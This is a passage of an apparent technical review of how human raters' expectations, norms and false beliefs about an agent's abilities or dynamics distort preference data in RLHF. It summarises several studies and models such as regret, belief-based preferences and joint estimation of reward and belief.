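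The children had heard only what was common, and then treated it as a rule. A rater does something similar when they prefer a noon run because robots usually run at noon. The survey of adults is harder to interpret, because people may also do something more often when they think it is justified.

People's views of what is good can also influence what they judge to be usual. Bear and Knobe (2017), in *Normality*, asked 92 people about 20 quantities, such as daily hours of television. One group estimated the average amount, another gave the ideal and a third gave the normal amount. Their answers for television were 4.0, 2.3 and 3.0 hours, respectively. The normal amount fell between the average and the ideal for 14 of the 20 quantities. One exception was how late a doctor is, for which people gave 18 minutes as both average and normal, and 4 minutes as ideal.

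In a later experiment, 302 people saw pictures of 100 "stagnars", an invented hunting tool, for one second each. Every picture came with a grade from A to F for how well a stagnar of that length worked. Some people then adjusted a slider to show a normal stagnar and others to show an average one. People made the normal stagnar longer when the ones they had seen were longer, and also when the best ones were longer. The average stagnar also followed the lengths they had seen, but moved slightly away from the best length.

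These questions were about quantities and tools, and nobody had to predict an agent's behaviour. Still, the answers suggest that an experimenter should avoid asking which of two behaviours is more normal, since people are likely to mix what they expect with what they prefer. Knobe (2022), in *The Average Isn't Normal*, argues that people ordinarily tend to use a value-laden notion of normality like this instead of a purely statistical average.

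Language models used in place of human raters might also mix what is usual with what is good. *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs* (2024) asked a language model for an average value, an ideal value and a sample in each of 36 categories. The sample fell on the ideal side of the average in 24 categories, compared with 18 expected by chance.

### Describing a fact and judging a violation

Sometimes raters answer the question they were asked, but the designer uses their answers for a different one. In *Judging facts, judging norms*, Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023) tested what happens when developers use labels that only describe facts to train a program to judge rule violations.

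The researchers invented four rules, for office clothing, school meals, dogs in apartment buildings and comments in an online forum. Each rule banned three features, such as a dog being large, and each setting had 2,000 images or texts to label. In the descriptive condition, people said whether each feature was present, without seeing the rule. The researchers then counted an item as a violation for each person who had marked any of the three features as present. In the normative condition, people read the rule, said whether the item broke it and then gave their reasons. Twenty people labelled each item in each condition.

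The descriptive condition produced more violations in every setting, although the two conditions should logically give the same result. The average gap was less than 8 percentage points for clothing and comments and between 15 and 20 points for meals and dogs. If 11 out of 20 people call a dog large, but only 8 out of 20 say that it breaks a rule against large dogs, a majority vote bans the dog under the first set of labels but not the second.

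People who saw the rule also knew more about the situation, which could have explained the gap, so Balagopalan and colleagues told another group what the descriptions were for, such as deciding whether clothes could be worn in an office. The gap remained. It also didn't depend on whether people judged the violation before or after the facts, or on whether the question was about breaking the rule or complying with it. The researchers suggest that people give an object the benefit of the doubt when a wrong answer could harm someone.

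The researchers also trained programs on each kind of label and tested them on new objects, using people's direct judgements of violation as the correct answers. Programs trained on descriptive labels were less accurate than those trained on normative labels, and more often predicted violations where people saw none. Using descriptive labels reduced accuracy as much as corrupting 20 to 40 per cent of the normative labels or discarding 50 to 95 per cent of the training data.

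This study measures how much worse a model does when it is trained on answers to one question as if they answered another. It cannot show how often raters swap questions, because the researchers assigned the questions. It does not cover expectations of an agent, and its normative labels are not preferences, since someone can judge that a dog breaks the rule while wishing the building allowed it. The loss in performance could well be larger for expectations and preferences, which can differ even in principle.

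### How people drive and how they want to be driven

Developers of self-driving cars can make a related mistake by recording how someone usually drives and assuming the person wants their car to drive the same way. *Do You Want Your Autonomous Car To Drive Like You?* (Basu, Yang and colleagues, 2018) tested this assumption with 15 students in a driving simulator.

In the first session, the students drove a 9.6-mile track. In the second, they sat as passengers while the simulated car drove parts of it in four styles: aggressive, defensive, another student's and their own. The researchers changed the scenery and smoothed the recordings so that nobody could recognise their own driving by the simulator's quirks. For each of four driving tasks, the students rated how much they would like each style for everyday use and how similar it was to their own. The researchers scored how defensive each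 style was using features such as the distance to other cars.

Overall, the students preferred a more defensive style than their own, but they also preferred the style they believed was their own. On each task, 80 to 93 per cent gave their top rating to the style they thought was closest to theirs, and the defensiveness of their top-rated style had a correlation of 0.86 with that of the style they thought was theirs. But 46 to 67 per cent failed to identify their real style, and the correlation between the style they thought was theirs and their real style was only 0.40. One student, while watching their own driving, complained that the car left more room than they would have.

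The difference between the students' own driving style and the style they preferred was significant in only two of the four tasks. In a third, where the car in front slowed down and forced a lane change, the preferred style was on average more aggressive than the students' own. The sample was small, and the tests treated about 60 ratings from 15 people as if they were independent. The simulator also didn't move, which may have made speeds feel lower. Each student rated preference and similarity in the same interview, so some may have decided that they liked a ride and then concluded that it resembled their own driving.

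The study compares students' driving habits, their beliefs about those habits and their preferences. A car that copied the habits would often drive in a way its passenger didn't want, even though the recording of them was accurate. The study did not ask what the students expected a self-driving car to do.

### When the usual is evidence of the good

Removing all information about what is usual from preference data would be a mistake, because what is usual can be evidence of what is good. Suppose the cleaning robot has a strong and a gentle brush setting, and the owner can't tell which is better for a wool rug. Seven of their ten neighbours use the gentle setting. If each neighbour chose independently and had a 60 per cent chance of choosing correctly, and both settings were equally likely to be better beforehand, the odds that the gentle setting is better are $(0.6/0.4)^{7-3} = 5.1$ to 1.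 An owner who prefers the gentle setting for this reason is using good evidence. But if the seven neighbours just never changed the factory setting, their number is not evidence that the gentle setting is better for the rug.

The same problem makes typicality bias hard to measure. *Verbalized Sampling* reports that five base models, with no training on human ratings, gave a higher probability to the preferred response in about 52 to 62 per cent of pairs across four datasets, and takes this as evidence of bias. But typical text is also more likely to be grammatical, clear and relevant, and people have good reasons to prefer such text. Matching responses on correctness controls for only one of the qualities that make a response helpful, so some of the measured $\alpha$ may reflect real quality.

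In the example of the three jokes, suppose $\alpha$ is 0.2 and half of it reflects quality, while the other half reflects bias. If a developer removed only the bias, the exponent would be 2 and the model would tell the most typical joke 66 per cent of the time. Removing all of $\alpha$ would lower this share to 50 per cent, and the model would tell the two worse jokes too often.

In the driving study, the style students thought was their own was a very good guide to what they wanted, even though their actual driving was a poor one. A designer who discarded these similarity ratings because they were not preferences would lose useful information.

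### Remedies

The simplest remedy with good experimental support is to ask raters the question that their answers will be used to settle. In the forum setting, Balagopalan and colleagues found that replacing descriptive labels with normative ones raised the accuracy of a small language model by 5.5 per cent, while moving to a larger model with the descriptive labels raised it by 2.1 per cent. Explaining the purpose of the labels was not a reliable substitute, and there it increased the share of comments with a significant difference between the two conditions from about 4 to 10 per cent. The researchers also advise testing a program on answers to the question it will face, because a test set with the wrong kind of label would hide the error.

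Basu and colleagues had passengers experience and rate four driving styles, which revealed preferences that were not apparent from the recordings. The ratings showed which of these styles the passengers liked best, but not which style would have been ideal.

Other remedies are meant to restore variety to a language model's output after biased training. Zhang, Yu and colleagues ask the model for five responses along with their probabilities. They reason that even a model that has lost variety will answer this request with its most typical *set* of responses, which can resemble the range of the base model. In creative writing, this made responses 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse, by one measure, as an ordinary request did. The method takes more computation than writing one response, and it works better with more capable models.

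Much of the gain may come from asking for several responses at once. When people rated the variety of jokes from 1 to 4, the average was 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for a plain list and 3.01 for a list with probabilities. Adding probabilities made more difference for poems, where the averages were 1.90, 2.07 and 2.39. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found that the *Verbalized Sampling* method did about as well as asking for all possible answers, or worse. On a set of simple questions, GPT-4o reached 93 per cent coverage within 100 answers when asked for all possible answers, and 78 per cent with the original *Verbalized Sampling* prompt.

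Developers can also change the training. *Alignment Tuning for Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes one method that selects good but rare responses for the training data and another that rewards novelty and surprise as well as usefulness. The second is almost the reverse of Explicable Policy Search, which penalises surprise.

More variety would hardly help the cleaning robot's owner, who has one clear preference. A robot that varied its starting time would still interrupt some of their calls.

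## How preferences depend on what raters expect the agent to do next

Raters who sincerely report which clip they prefer still rely on what they expect the agent to do next, because a clip usually ends before the task does. Suppose the owner of the cleaning robot compares a clip of it squeezing behind the sofa with one of it staying on the open floor. There is more dust behind the sofa, but the robot has to get out again. An owner who expects it to get out will prefer the first clip, and one who expects it to get stuck will prefer the second, even if both care equally about removing dust and about not having to free the robot.

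### Three models of a preference

The formula that links scores to answers does not specify what the score of a clip measures. Researchers have proposed three possibilities:

| Model | Score of a clip | What the rater takes into account |
|---|---|---|
| Summed reward | $\sum_t r(s_t,a_t)$ | The reward collected during the clip |
| Regret | $\sum_t A^*(s_t,a_t)$ | How good each action is if the agent acts perfectly afterwards |
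| Belief-based | $\sum_t A^{\pi_b}(s_t,a_t)$ | How good each action is if the agent afterwards acts as the rater imagines |

All three models use the same logistic formula. $A^*$ is the advantage under an optimal policy, so it is 0 for an optimal action and negative for any other. Regret is $-A^*$. $\pi_b$ is the policy the rater imagines the agent following.

Christiano and colleagues assumed that people choose between two clips of an agent's behaviour by adding up the rewards in each. Knox and colleagues object that this ignores where the agent is when a clip ends. In one of their examples, a car speeds towards a brick wall and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other clip, a car that was about to crash escapes with a scrape. Only the scrape lowers the reward within a clip, so the summed-reward model predicts that people will prefer the car that is about to hit the wall.

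When the results of actions are certain, the regret model's score for a clip is

$$\sum_t r(s_t,a_t) + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) - V^*(s_{\text{start}}),$$

which is the reward collected plus the change in how good the agent's situation is. Suppose every step costs 1 point until the agent reaches a goal. Two steps towards the goal cost 2 points but leave the agent 2 points better off, so the score is 0. Two steps away from it cost 2 points and leave the agent 2 points worse off, so the score is −4. The summed reward is −2 for both.

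Knox and colleagues tested the first two models on 1,812 answers from 50 people, who had learned to play a game in which a van makes deliveries on a grid. The cross-entropy loss was 0.62 for summed reward and 0.57 for regret, compared with 0.69 for guessing. This means the models typically gave people's actual answers probabilities of 54 and 57 per cent, which is a modest difference. But the change in the van's situation also affected people's answers when the difference in summed reward stayed the same, so people seem to consider what comes after a clip. The data do not show that they assume perfect play from then on, because the researchers did not compare regret with a model in which the rater imagines a worse driver.

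### When the agent makes mistakes

Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) propose the belief-based model in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF* (reinforcement learning from human feedback). They imagine a car that can reach its destination by a short road along the edge of a cliff or a longer road far from it. The short road is better for a perfect driver, but a car that cannot exactly reproduce the clip shown to the rater, or drives badly after the clip ends, may go over the edge. A rater who wrongly assumes perfect driving will prefer the cliff road and may train the car to take a route it cannot handle.

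They make this precise with a small decision problem adapted from one by Knox and colleagues. In the original, an agent can take a safe action worth 0 points or a gamble with an even chance of winning some amount or losing 10. If the win is worth 11 points, the gamble averages 0.5 and is the better choice, but if the win is worth 9, it averages −0.5 and is the worse one. A rater who compares summed rewards without error ranks the winning clip first, the safe clip second and the losing clip last in both cases, so their answers cannot show whether the gamble is worth taking. A rater who judges by regret ranks both gambling clips above the safe one in the first case and below it in the second.

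Dandekar and colleagues replace the chance event with a second decision by the agent. The safe action leads to 0 points. The risky action leads to a state where the agent itself chooses between a move that wins 10 points and a move that loses 10. If the agent makes the losing move with probability $q$, the risky action is worth

$$10(1-q) - 10q = 10 - 20q,$$

which is negative once the agent errs more than half the time.

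Suppose a rater sees only the first step of each option. Neither clip contains any reward, so the summed-reward model predicts an even split. The regret model scores the risky action 10 points higher and predicts that almost everyone will choose it. In the belief-based model, the prediction depends on $q$. If two raters both want the agent to win, the one who thinks it errs 40 per cent of the time chooses the risky action with probability 0.88, and the one who thinks it errs 60 per cent of the time chooses it with probability 0.12.

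Dandekar and colleagues point out that the rater can influence only the action they are judging, not the agent's later choices. The agent's second move can therefore be treated as a risk for the rater, even though the agent controls it.

### What a wrong belief can cost

Raters could assume that the agent is perfect, that it is as clumsy as it looks now, or something in between. Dandekar and colleagues define the ideal belief for a fixed set of pairs as one that leads raters to give labels that produce the best policy training can get from those pairs. Raters should assume perfect play if they answered infinitely many questions without error and the agent could learn any policy. With fewer answers or a limited agent, a different assumption may be better.

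Suppose the rater's estimate of the value of one action in one state differs from the ideal by $\delta$. Dandekar and colleagues show that the average return of the trained policy, $\pi_\delta$, is then at least

$$J(\pi_\delta) \geq J(\pi^*_{\text{post}}) - \frac{\delta}{1-\gamma},$$

where $\pi^*_{\text{post}}$ is the policy that results from the ideal belief. With $\delta = 2$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss is at most 20 points. If the rater is wrong about several actions, the largest error takes the place of $\delta$.

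The theorem applies to one-step clips and assumes that raters always pick the action they think is better, that the agent stores a separate choice for every state instead of generalising, and that training produces a deterministic policy that agrees with every answer. The factor $1/(1-\gamma)$ covers the worst case, in which the agent faces the misjudged decision at every step. If it faces the decision only once, at the start, the same proof limits the loss to $\delta$.

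The proof also needs the ideal belief to describe correctly what the trained agent will do, an assumption that Dandekar and colleagues do not list. Their definition requires only that the belief produce the right answers. In the decision problem, a rater who thinks the agent errs 49 per cent of the time will choose the risky action, which is the right answer if the agent learns from other comparisons always to make the winning move. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the agent then earns 9 points, because the payoff comes one step later. A rater who thinks it errs 51 per cent of the time chooses the safe action, and the agent earns 0. The risky action is worth 0.18 under the first belief and −0.18 under the second, so $\delta$ is 0.36 and the bound allows a loss of at most 3.6 points, but the actual loss is 9. The bound holds if we measure $\delta$ from the trained agent's true values instead.

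Dandekar and colleagues also ran a simulation in which the agent could not become perfect. On a grid of seven by seven cells, it had to travel from one corner to another along an edge where two cells were cliffs. Reaching the goal earned 200 points, falling off a cliff lost 200, and every other step cost 1. With probability $\epsilon$, the agent moved at random instead of as it had chosen. Simulated raters judged 100 random trajectories in the belief that this probability was $\epsilon'$, and the agent learned from their answers by the method of Hejna and colleagues, which fits a policy directly. The table gives the average returns:

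| Rater's belief ($\epsilon'$) | Agent's noise 0.0 | Noise 0.1 | Noise 0.3 | Noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | **7.92** | **3.11** | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | **−3.70** | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | **−7.36** |

In three of the four columns, raters who knew how noisy the agent was got the best result. The exception was a noise level of 0.1, where raters who assumed a perfect agent did better than those who were right (3.11 against 1.47). The 95 per cent confidence intervals are about 0.2 either way, so the gap is too large to be chance. Dandekar and colleagues had expected returns to fall as the belief moved further from the truth, but this did not happen consistently. For a perfect agent, raters who assumed noise of 0.5 did better than those who assumed 0.3.

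Correct beliefs about the agent also did not help much overall. Across the four noise levels, raters with correct beliefs averaged −0.42 points, and raters who always assumed a perfect agent averaged −0.37. Correct beliefs helped by 1.1 points when the agent was very unreliable (a noise of 0.5), but a designer who did not know how unreliable the agent would be could reasonably have told raters to assume it would be perfect.

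### Changing what raters believe about a car

Dandekar and colleagues tested whether people's preferences depend on what they believe about an agent's abilities. They recruited 259 people online for a study of a simulated self-driving car. One group first watched a video of the car obeying traffic laws and safely overtaking a slower car. Another group watched it drift across lanes and crash into obstacles. A third saw no video.

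Everyone then compared 15 pairs of clips. All the clips showed legal driving, and the two in each pair covered the same route for the same length of time. One showed faster driving that could go badly wrong if the car executed it imperfectly, and the other showed slower, safer driving. In one pair, for example, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. Every group saw the same clips, so the clips could not have caused any difference between the groups' answers.

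The researchers excluded people who failed attention checks, which left 146, and then randomly removed a few more to get 46 in each group. For each person, they averaged only the answers given with extremely high confidence. People who had seen the crash gave more cautious answers than those who had seen the safe driving ($p = 0.015$). Cliff's delta was 0.31, meaning a random person from the crash group would be more cautious than a random person from the safe group about two times in three, ignoring ties. The group that saw no video did not differ significantly from the crash group ($p = 0.229$) or the safe group ($p = 0.847$).

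Analysing only highly confident answers is a weakness, because a video may affect which answers people feel confident about as well as which clip they prefer. Suppose the crash makes people less sure about overtaking. The analysis will then exclude some people who still choose the faster clip, and the group will look more cautious even if nobody has changed their mind. Dandekar and colleagues could check this by repeating the analysis with all the answers.

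The crash video may also have reminded people of the dangers of driving in general. Participants' written comments about the car, which GPT-4 rated from 1 to 10, were more negative after the video, so it probably did change what they thought of the car. But that change may not have caused their more cautious preferences. To test this, another group could watch a human driver crash a different car. If they became just as cautious about the self-driving car, their expectations of it would not be the explanation.

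### Feedback on an agent that is still learning

The belief-based model does not specify where the imagined policy comes from. Dandekar and colleagues suggest that raters may base it on how the agent seems to behave now, on their experience of similar agents, or on a guess at how good such agents can get. MacGlashan and colleagues found that trainers reward or punish the same decision differently depending on the learner's current policy, which fits the first possibility.

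If raters judge by the current policy, their answers go out of date as the agent improves. In the decision problem, suppose the agent makes the losing move 60 per cent of the time early in training and 10 per cent of the time later. Early raters choose the risky action with probability 0.12, and later ones choose it almost every time. If a designer pools equal numbers of early and late answers, 56 per cent favour the risky action. The fitted score then puts that action ahead by only 0.24 points, although its real lead late in training is 8 points.

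Raters' early answers can also keep the agent from improving in a way that would make those answers wrong. If the agent learns from them to avoid the risky action, it gets no practice at the second move, so it may keep making the losing move 60 per cent of the time when it gets there. Raters who watch it will then be right to prefer the safe action.

Dandekar and colleagues recommend collecting answers throughout training and regularly showing raters the agent's latest behaviour. This would keep raters' beliefs about the agent up to date, but the ideal belief depends on what the agent can do after training. Raters who base their judgements on an agent early in training will tend to be too cautious. Dandekar and colleagues also suggest telling raters about limits that training will not remove, such as a car's unusually wide turning circle, but note that this works only if raters have the expertise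 to understand what the limits imply.

### Treating an advantage as a reward

If people judge by regret, a designer who assumes that they compare summed rewards will train the agent to maximise summed advantages. When the learned advantages are exact, this leaves the best policy unchanged, as *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* proves for ordinary advantages and Hejna and colleagues prove for soft ones. The highest possible total is 0, and the agent gets it by taking the best action at every step, whatever the discount factor. In simulations, agents learned faster from advantages than from the true reward, because each advantage immediately reflects whether the agent chose well. But this training is unnecessary, since the agent could simply take the action with the highest advantage.

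Fitted scores are never exact, and a small error can have the same effect as adding a constant to the score of every step. If the best actions around a loop score 0.1 instead of 0, the agent will circle forever, even if it should finish the task. If they score −0.1, it will end the task even when it should continue. The researchers compared agents that maximised the total score with agents that took the highest-scoring action in 1,080 simulated runs. Performance differed in 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which agent would do better.

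One partial remedy is to include clips that continue past the end of the task, with no reward for the extra steps. This moved the highest score in each state closer to 0, but not exactly to 0. Subtracting each state's highest score from all its scores removed the problem in 90 small grids, but the researchers advise against it because it could change the best policy if people had actually compared summed rewards.

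With belief-based preferences, treating advantages as rewards can even correct a rater's false belief about the agent. The rater who thinks the agent makes the losing move 60 per cent of the time values the position after the risky action at −2. Apart from a constant that both options share, the risky action therefore scores −2 at the first step and the safe one scores 0. At the second step, the winning move has an advantage of 12 and the losing move has −8. An agent that takes the highest-scoring action at each step plays safe and gets 0, but an agent that maximises the total score takes the risky action and then the winning move, for a total of 10.

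If the agent actually errs 60 per cent of the time, its second step scores $0.4 \times 12 - 0.6 \times 8 = 0$ on average. The risky option then totals −2, so the agent correctly chooses the safe one. The rater's belief does not affect this result because an advantage is the reward plus the change in the value the rater assigns to the agent's situation, and those changes cancel over a whole trajectory. This works only if the scores are accurate and on the same scale across states, and the rater is right about how the world works. The grid experiment used a method that chooses actions directly, so it could not benefit from this correction.

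The same question arises when developers train a chatbot on people's comparisons of its replies. They usually treat each reply as a separate task with no future, which is the same as setting the discount factor to 0. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* points out that this is hard to justify if the scores learned from the comparisons are rewards, because a conversation has several turns. If the scores are advantages, they already take later turns into account, so choosing the reply with the highest score is correct.

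A rater can take later turns into account only by imagining them. Suppose one reply answers a vague question immediately and another asks what the user meant. Asking is better if the chatbot will make good use of the answer. A rater who expects it to ignore the answer will prefer the immediate reply. A developer who trains on that preference will teach the chatbot to ask fewer questions, even if it has become good at using the answers.

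### Bringing raters closer to a model

Designers can try to get people to answer in the way a formula assumes, instead of looking for a formula that fits people's answers. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues tested three ways of doing this with the van game. They showed people each clip's summed reward or regret, trained people to work out one of these numbers and judge by it, or changed only the wording of the question. In one version of the training experiment, people learned the method in the van game and then judged clips from a space game with different rewards.

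The table gives the percentage of answers that agreed with the model the researchers were aiming for, first without the intervention and then with it:

| Intervention | Aiming for summed reward | Aiming for regret |
|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | 48.6 → 75.3 | 55.9 → 75.8 |
| Training, same game | 53.7 → 75.5 | 68.8 → 75.4 |
| Training, different game | 60.0 → 86.3 | 72.9 → 72.6 |
| Rewording the question | 54.8 → 65.2 | 69.9 → 68.7 |

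In every experiment, the control group's preferences matched regret more often than summed reward, which supports Knox and colleagues' account of how people choose without instructions. This also left less room for improvement when the researchers tried to make people's preferences follow regret.

Showing raters the numbers had a large effect, but designers can do this only if they already know the reward function and so don't need to learn it. Training raters is more practical, but training them to judge by regret did not carry over to the space game. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspected fatigue, because people trained on regret reported more difficulty concentrating than those trained on summed reward. They were also less confident that they could work out the number they had been trained to use.

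In the rewording experiment, the control group answered the question "Which path do you prefer?" Asking which path had "better immediate outcomes" moved answers about 10 percentage points towards summed reward, but asking which path reflected "better decision-making" did not move them towards regret. The paper's summary table lists the second result as a slight improvement in accuracy, but the detailed figures show a slight fall. In a version of the game with random teleportation, the decision-making question lowered agreement with regret from 65.9 to 61.2 per cent, though not statistically significantly.

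The researchers found all six increases in the table statistically significant, but their tests treated each answer as independent. In every experiment except the first, each group had only 9 or 10 people, giving about 50 answers each, so one person who judged unusually could have had a large effect. In the experiment with training in the same game, the researchers also excluded 9 of 19 people from the control group for poor understanding or inattention, but only 1 of 11 from the group trained on regret. The remaining people in the two groups may therefore have differed in more than their training.

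When people's preferences matched a model more closely, the rewards learned from them were usually better, but not always. People trained in the van game to judge by summed reward did so much more consistently, yet the rewards learned from their answers often produced poor policies. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the clips they used. Few pairs included a clip that finished the task early, so there was no way to tell from the answers whether each step should add or subtract a constant. Adding 50 artificial comparisons with such clips improved the results.

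### Modelling raters or instructing them

Knox and colleagues' first approach was to model how raters actually answer. Its main advantage is that people can answer naturally, without learning a procedure or being told what to ignore. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues argue that no such model will match people's answers exactly, because people differ and many influences on their answers are hard to describe mathematically. Even a perfect model might be too slow to fit or need too many answers, so designers may want people to judge in a simpler way.

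The researchers say that their interventions change how people turn their values into answers, not the values. This was easy to check in the van game, because the researchers had taught everyone what each event was worth. In most real tasks, nobody knows the rater's reward function in advance, so a designer cannot easily tell whether an instruction has removed a distortion or suppressed something the rater cares about. People trained to judge by summed reward rated their agreement with that rule at only 4.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 6.3 for people trained on regret. Some people in the summed-reward group were apparently giving answers they did not believe in.

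Asking raters to judge only what happens in a clip would reduce the influence of their expectations, but it would also remove useful warnings. A rater who follows the instruction has no reason to object to a clip that ends with a car about to hit a wall. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest collecting separate sets of answers under different instructions. One set could show that winning a lottery is better than losing, and another that buying the ticket was a bad decision.

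Designers often know more about an agent's abilities than raters do, so there is a stronger case for telling raters about those abilities than for modelling their mistaken beliefs about them. None of Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues' interventions told people how well the van would drive after the clip. A designer could state this in the question, for example by asking which clip is better if the van takes a wrong turn once in every ten moves afterwards.

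The designer can also ask raters what they expect. If the robot's owner prefers the clip on the open floor, the designer can ask how likely they think the robot is to get out from behind the sofa. Suppose the owner says 30 per cent, but in tests the robot gets out 95 per cent of the time. The designer can share the test result and repeat the comparison. If the owner now chooses the clip behind the sofa, they had been worried about the robot getting stuck. Otherwise, they have some other reason for preferring the open floor.

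## When the person is wrong about how the agent's world works

An agent can press one of two switches. The left switch takes it to an unsafe state and the right switch takes it to a safe one, and in either state it can do nothing more. Its supervisor wants it to end up safe but believes that the left switch leads to the safe state and the right switch to the unsafe one. If the supervisor writes a reward that gives points for pressing switches, they will give more points for the left one, and an agent that maximises this reward will end up in the unsafe state. They would reject any reward that favoured the right switch.

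The example comes from Malek Mechergui and Sarath Sreedharan's *Expectation Alignment*. The supervisor's goal is sound and the agent can reach it, but the supervisor is wrong about how the world will respond to the agent's actions. This differs from the error studied by Dandekar and colleagues, in which raters misjudge an agent's skill and so are wrong about what it will do next. The supervisor's error can also distort a reward that a program learns from people's answers, where it is harder to notice because nobody writes the reward down.

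### Ratings that reverse a preference

Gong and Zhang studied the problem in *What Is It You Really Want of Me?* (2020), which is also a chapter of Gong's dissertation. One of their examples is a robot vacuum cleaner that slips on hardwood and may get stuck there. An owner who doesn't know this sees the robot skip the hardwood living room and gives it a low rating. If the robot gets stuck in the living room and slowly cleans it, the owner may give it a high rating, thinking it was designed to clean one room at a time. A program that assumes the owner knows the robot slips on hardwood could conclude that they want it to get stuck.

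Gong and Zhang assume that people rate a behaviour by comparing it with the one they would expect from a noisily rational agent that shares their goals and lives in the world they imagine. If $\tilde\pi$ is this imagined policy and $g_{\max}$ is the highest possible rating, the predicted rating of a clip with $n$ steps is

$$\tilde g = g_{\max}\Big(\prod_{t=1}^{n}\tilde\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\Big)^{1/n}.$$

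On a scale up to 10, a clip of two actions with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets a rating of 6, because the geometric mean of the probabilities is 0.6.

In the switch example, the supervisor might expect the left switch with probability 0.9, and so rate a clip of the left switch 9 and a clip of the right switch 1. A program that has a correct model of the switches, and assumes that the supervisor has it too, can fit these ratings only by inferring that the supervisor values the unsafe state more. It would estimate the difference at $\ln 9 = 2.20$ points, which is the right size but has the wrong sign.

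The mistake can also spread to situations where the false belief would not have mattered. Gong describes a waterproof delivery robot whose user thinks rain might damage it and so prefers covered routes on wet days. The robot may learn that covered routes are valuable in themselves and take long detours through them on sunny days.

### Estimating the goal and the belief together

Gong and Zhang address this by jointly estimating the person's reward function and beliefs about the dynamics. The reward of a state is a weighted sum of features, such as whether the robot is wet.

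The program starts with a probability distribution over possible weights and another over possible beliefs. It draws samples from both and works out what policy each sample would lead the person to expect. It then predicts the ratings and shifts the distributions towards the samples that predicted the real ratings best. This is a form of variational inference, which approximates a complicated probability distribution with the closest match among simpler ones.

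Gong and Zhang tested the method on a simulated grid of 49 cells, with a reward in one corner and a penalty in another. One simulated person thought that the "up" action moved the agent down and the "down" action moved it up. Another had all four directions wrong. The method's reward estimates were at a distance of 12.2 from the true values for the first person and 12.6 for the second. When the researchers instead assumed that each person knew the true dynamics, the distances were 26.7 and 24.0, and the learned rewards were almost opposite to the true ones. A variant of an earlier method that also estimates both the rewards and the person's beliefs about the dynamics fell in between, at 16.4 and 17.6.

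They also ran a study with people, in which a robot fetched coffee. It could use an umbrella in the rain, but doing so risked spilling the coffee. One group saw a humanoid robot and another saw a mobile robot, with 12 valid participants in each. Before rating eight demonstrations, participants said how likely they thought the robot was to spill coffee while using an umbrella, and how much they minded it getting wet. On a scale of 1 to 5, they rated the humanoid's risk of spilling at 3.58 and the mobile robot's at 2.92, although the researchers had made the humanoid less likely to spill. They also minded the humanoid getting wet more (3.67 against 2.83).

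From the ratings alone, the method correctly inferred that people thought the humanoid spilled more and that they minded more about it getting wet. The version that assumed people's beliefs were correct got the second inference backwards. The direct questions are a useful check because the program did not have the answers. But the comparison between the two versions depends on which of two small groups minded more, which a random guess would get right half the time.

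### What choices alone cannot reveal

The supervisor may have rated the left switch 9 because they want the safe state and have confused the switches, or because they want the unsafe state and know what the switches do. Both explanations predict the same rating for each switch, so no number of further ratings would show which is correct.

Gong acknowledges that the solution is not unique, and that estimating beliefs along with rewards makes this worse. A program has to rely on prior assumptions about which goals and beliefs are plausible. If it assumes that people are usually right about the world, it will infer that the supervisor wants the unsafe state. If it assumes that people usually want to be safe, it will infer that the supervisor has confused the switches. The second assumption is better here, but it comes from general knowledge about people, not from the ratings.

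In a later method, Gong uses comparisons instead of ratings and scores each clip by

$$\sum_t \Big[\log T_H(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t) + r(s_t,a_t)\Big],$$

where $T_H$ is the believed dynamics. This is similar to the surrogate reward that Gong and Zhang fit to expectation comparisons, but the person's own reward replaces the log policy. The program assumes to begin with that the person's beliefs are close to the true dynamics, which it estimates from the agent's experience.

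In one simulation, the agent had to choose between ice and sand that could trap it, as in the tests of Explicable Policy Search, and the simulated person again wrongly thought the ice was more dangerous. With 800 comparisons, Gong's agent learned to take the ice and did as well as an agent trained on the true reward. A standard method that learned only a reward sent its agent through the sand. Gong's method also controlled two simulated walking robots better than the standard one, but neither method matched an agent trained on the true reward at landing a spacecraft in an invisible wind.

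The formula makes a strong assumption about how people choose, because it gives a clip a higher score when they find its outcome more likely. For example, two one-step clips might show the cleaning robot approaching the bedroom, with the door turning out to be open in one and shut in the other. Both clips have the same state and action, so they have the same reward term. If the owner picks the clip with the open door nine times out of ten because they would like the bedroom cleaned, the program misreads that preference as a belief that an open door is nine times as likely as a shut one. The simulated people in Gong's tests chose on the basis of a known reward and a known belief, so the tests don't show whether the formula could separate reward from belief in real people's answers.

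### Judging a clip by where it ends

Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, propose a way to separate goals from beliefs that doesn't require estimating the believed dynamics at all. They assume that people score a clip by its bootstrapped return,

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T),$$

which is the reward collected during the clip plus the value that the person puts on the final state. That value reflects whatever they believe about the future, whether or not it is true.

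In one example, a robot looks for treasure on a grid and loses 1 point for every step. One clip shows it taking a single step to the left edge, and another shows it taking two steps in the other direction. Suppose everyone values the end of the two-step clip at 6 points, which gives that clip a score of 4. A person who thinks the grid wraps around, so that the robot can leave on the left and reappear on the right, might value the left edge at 8 points and score the one-step clip at 7. Someone who thinks the left edge is a dead end might value it at 2 points and score the same clip at 1. They choose different clips only because they value the left edge differently, since both want the treasure and subtract 1 point for each step.

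A program can tell the reward from the value using clips that end in the same state. If one route reaches a cell in two steps and another in three, the value of the cell is the same for both, so a person who prefers the shorter route must be responding to the reward along the way. Once the program knows the rewards, it can infer the values from comparisons of clips that end in different states.

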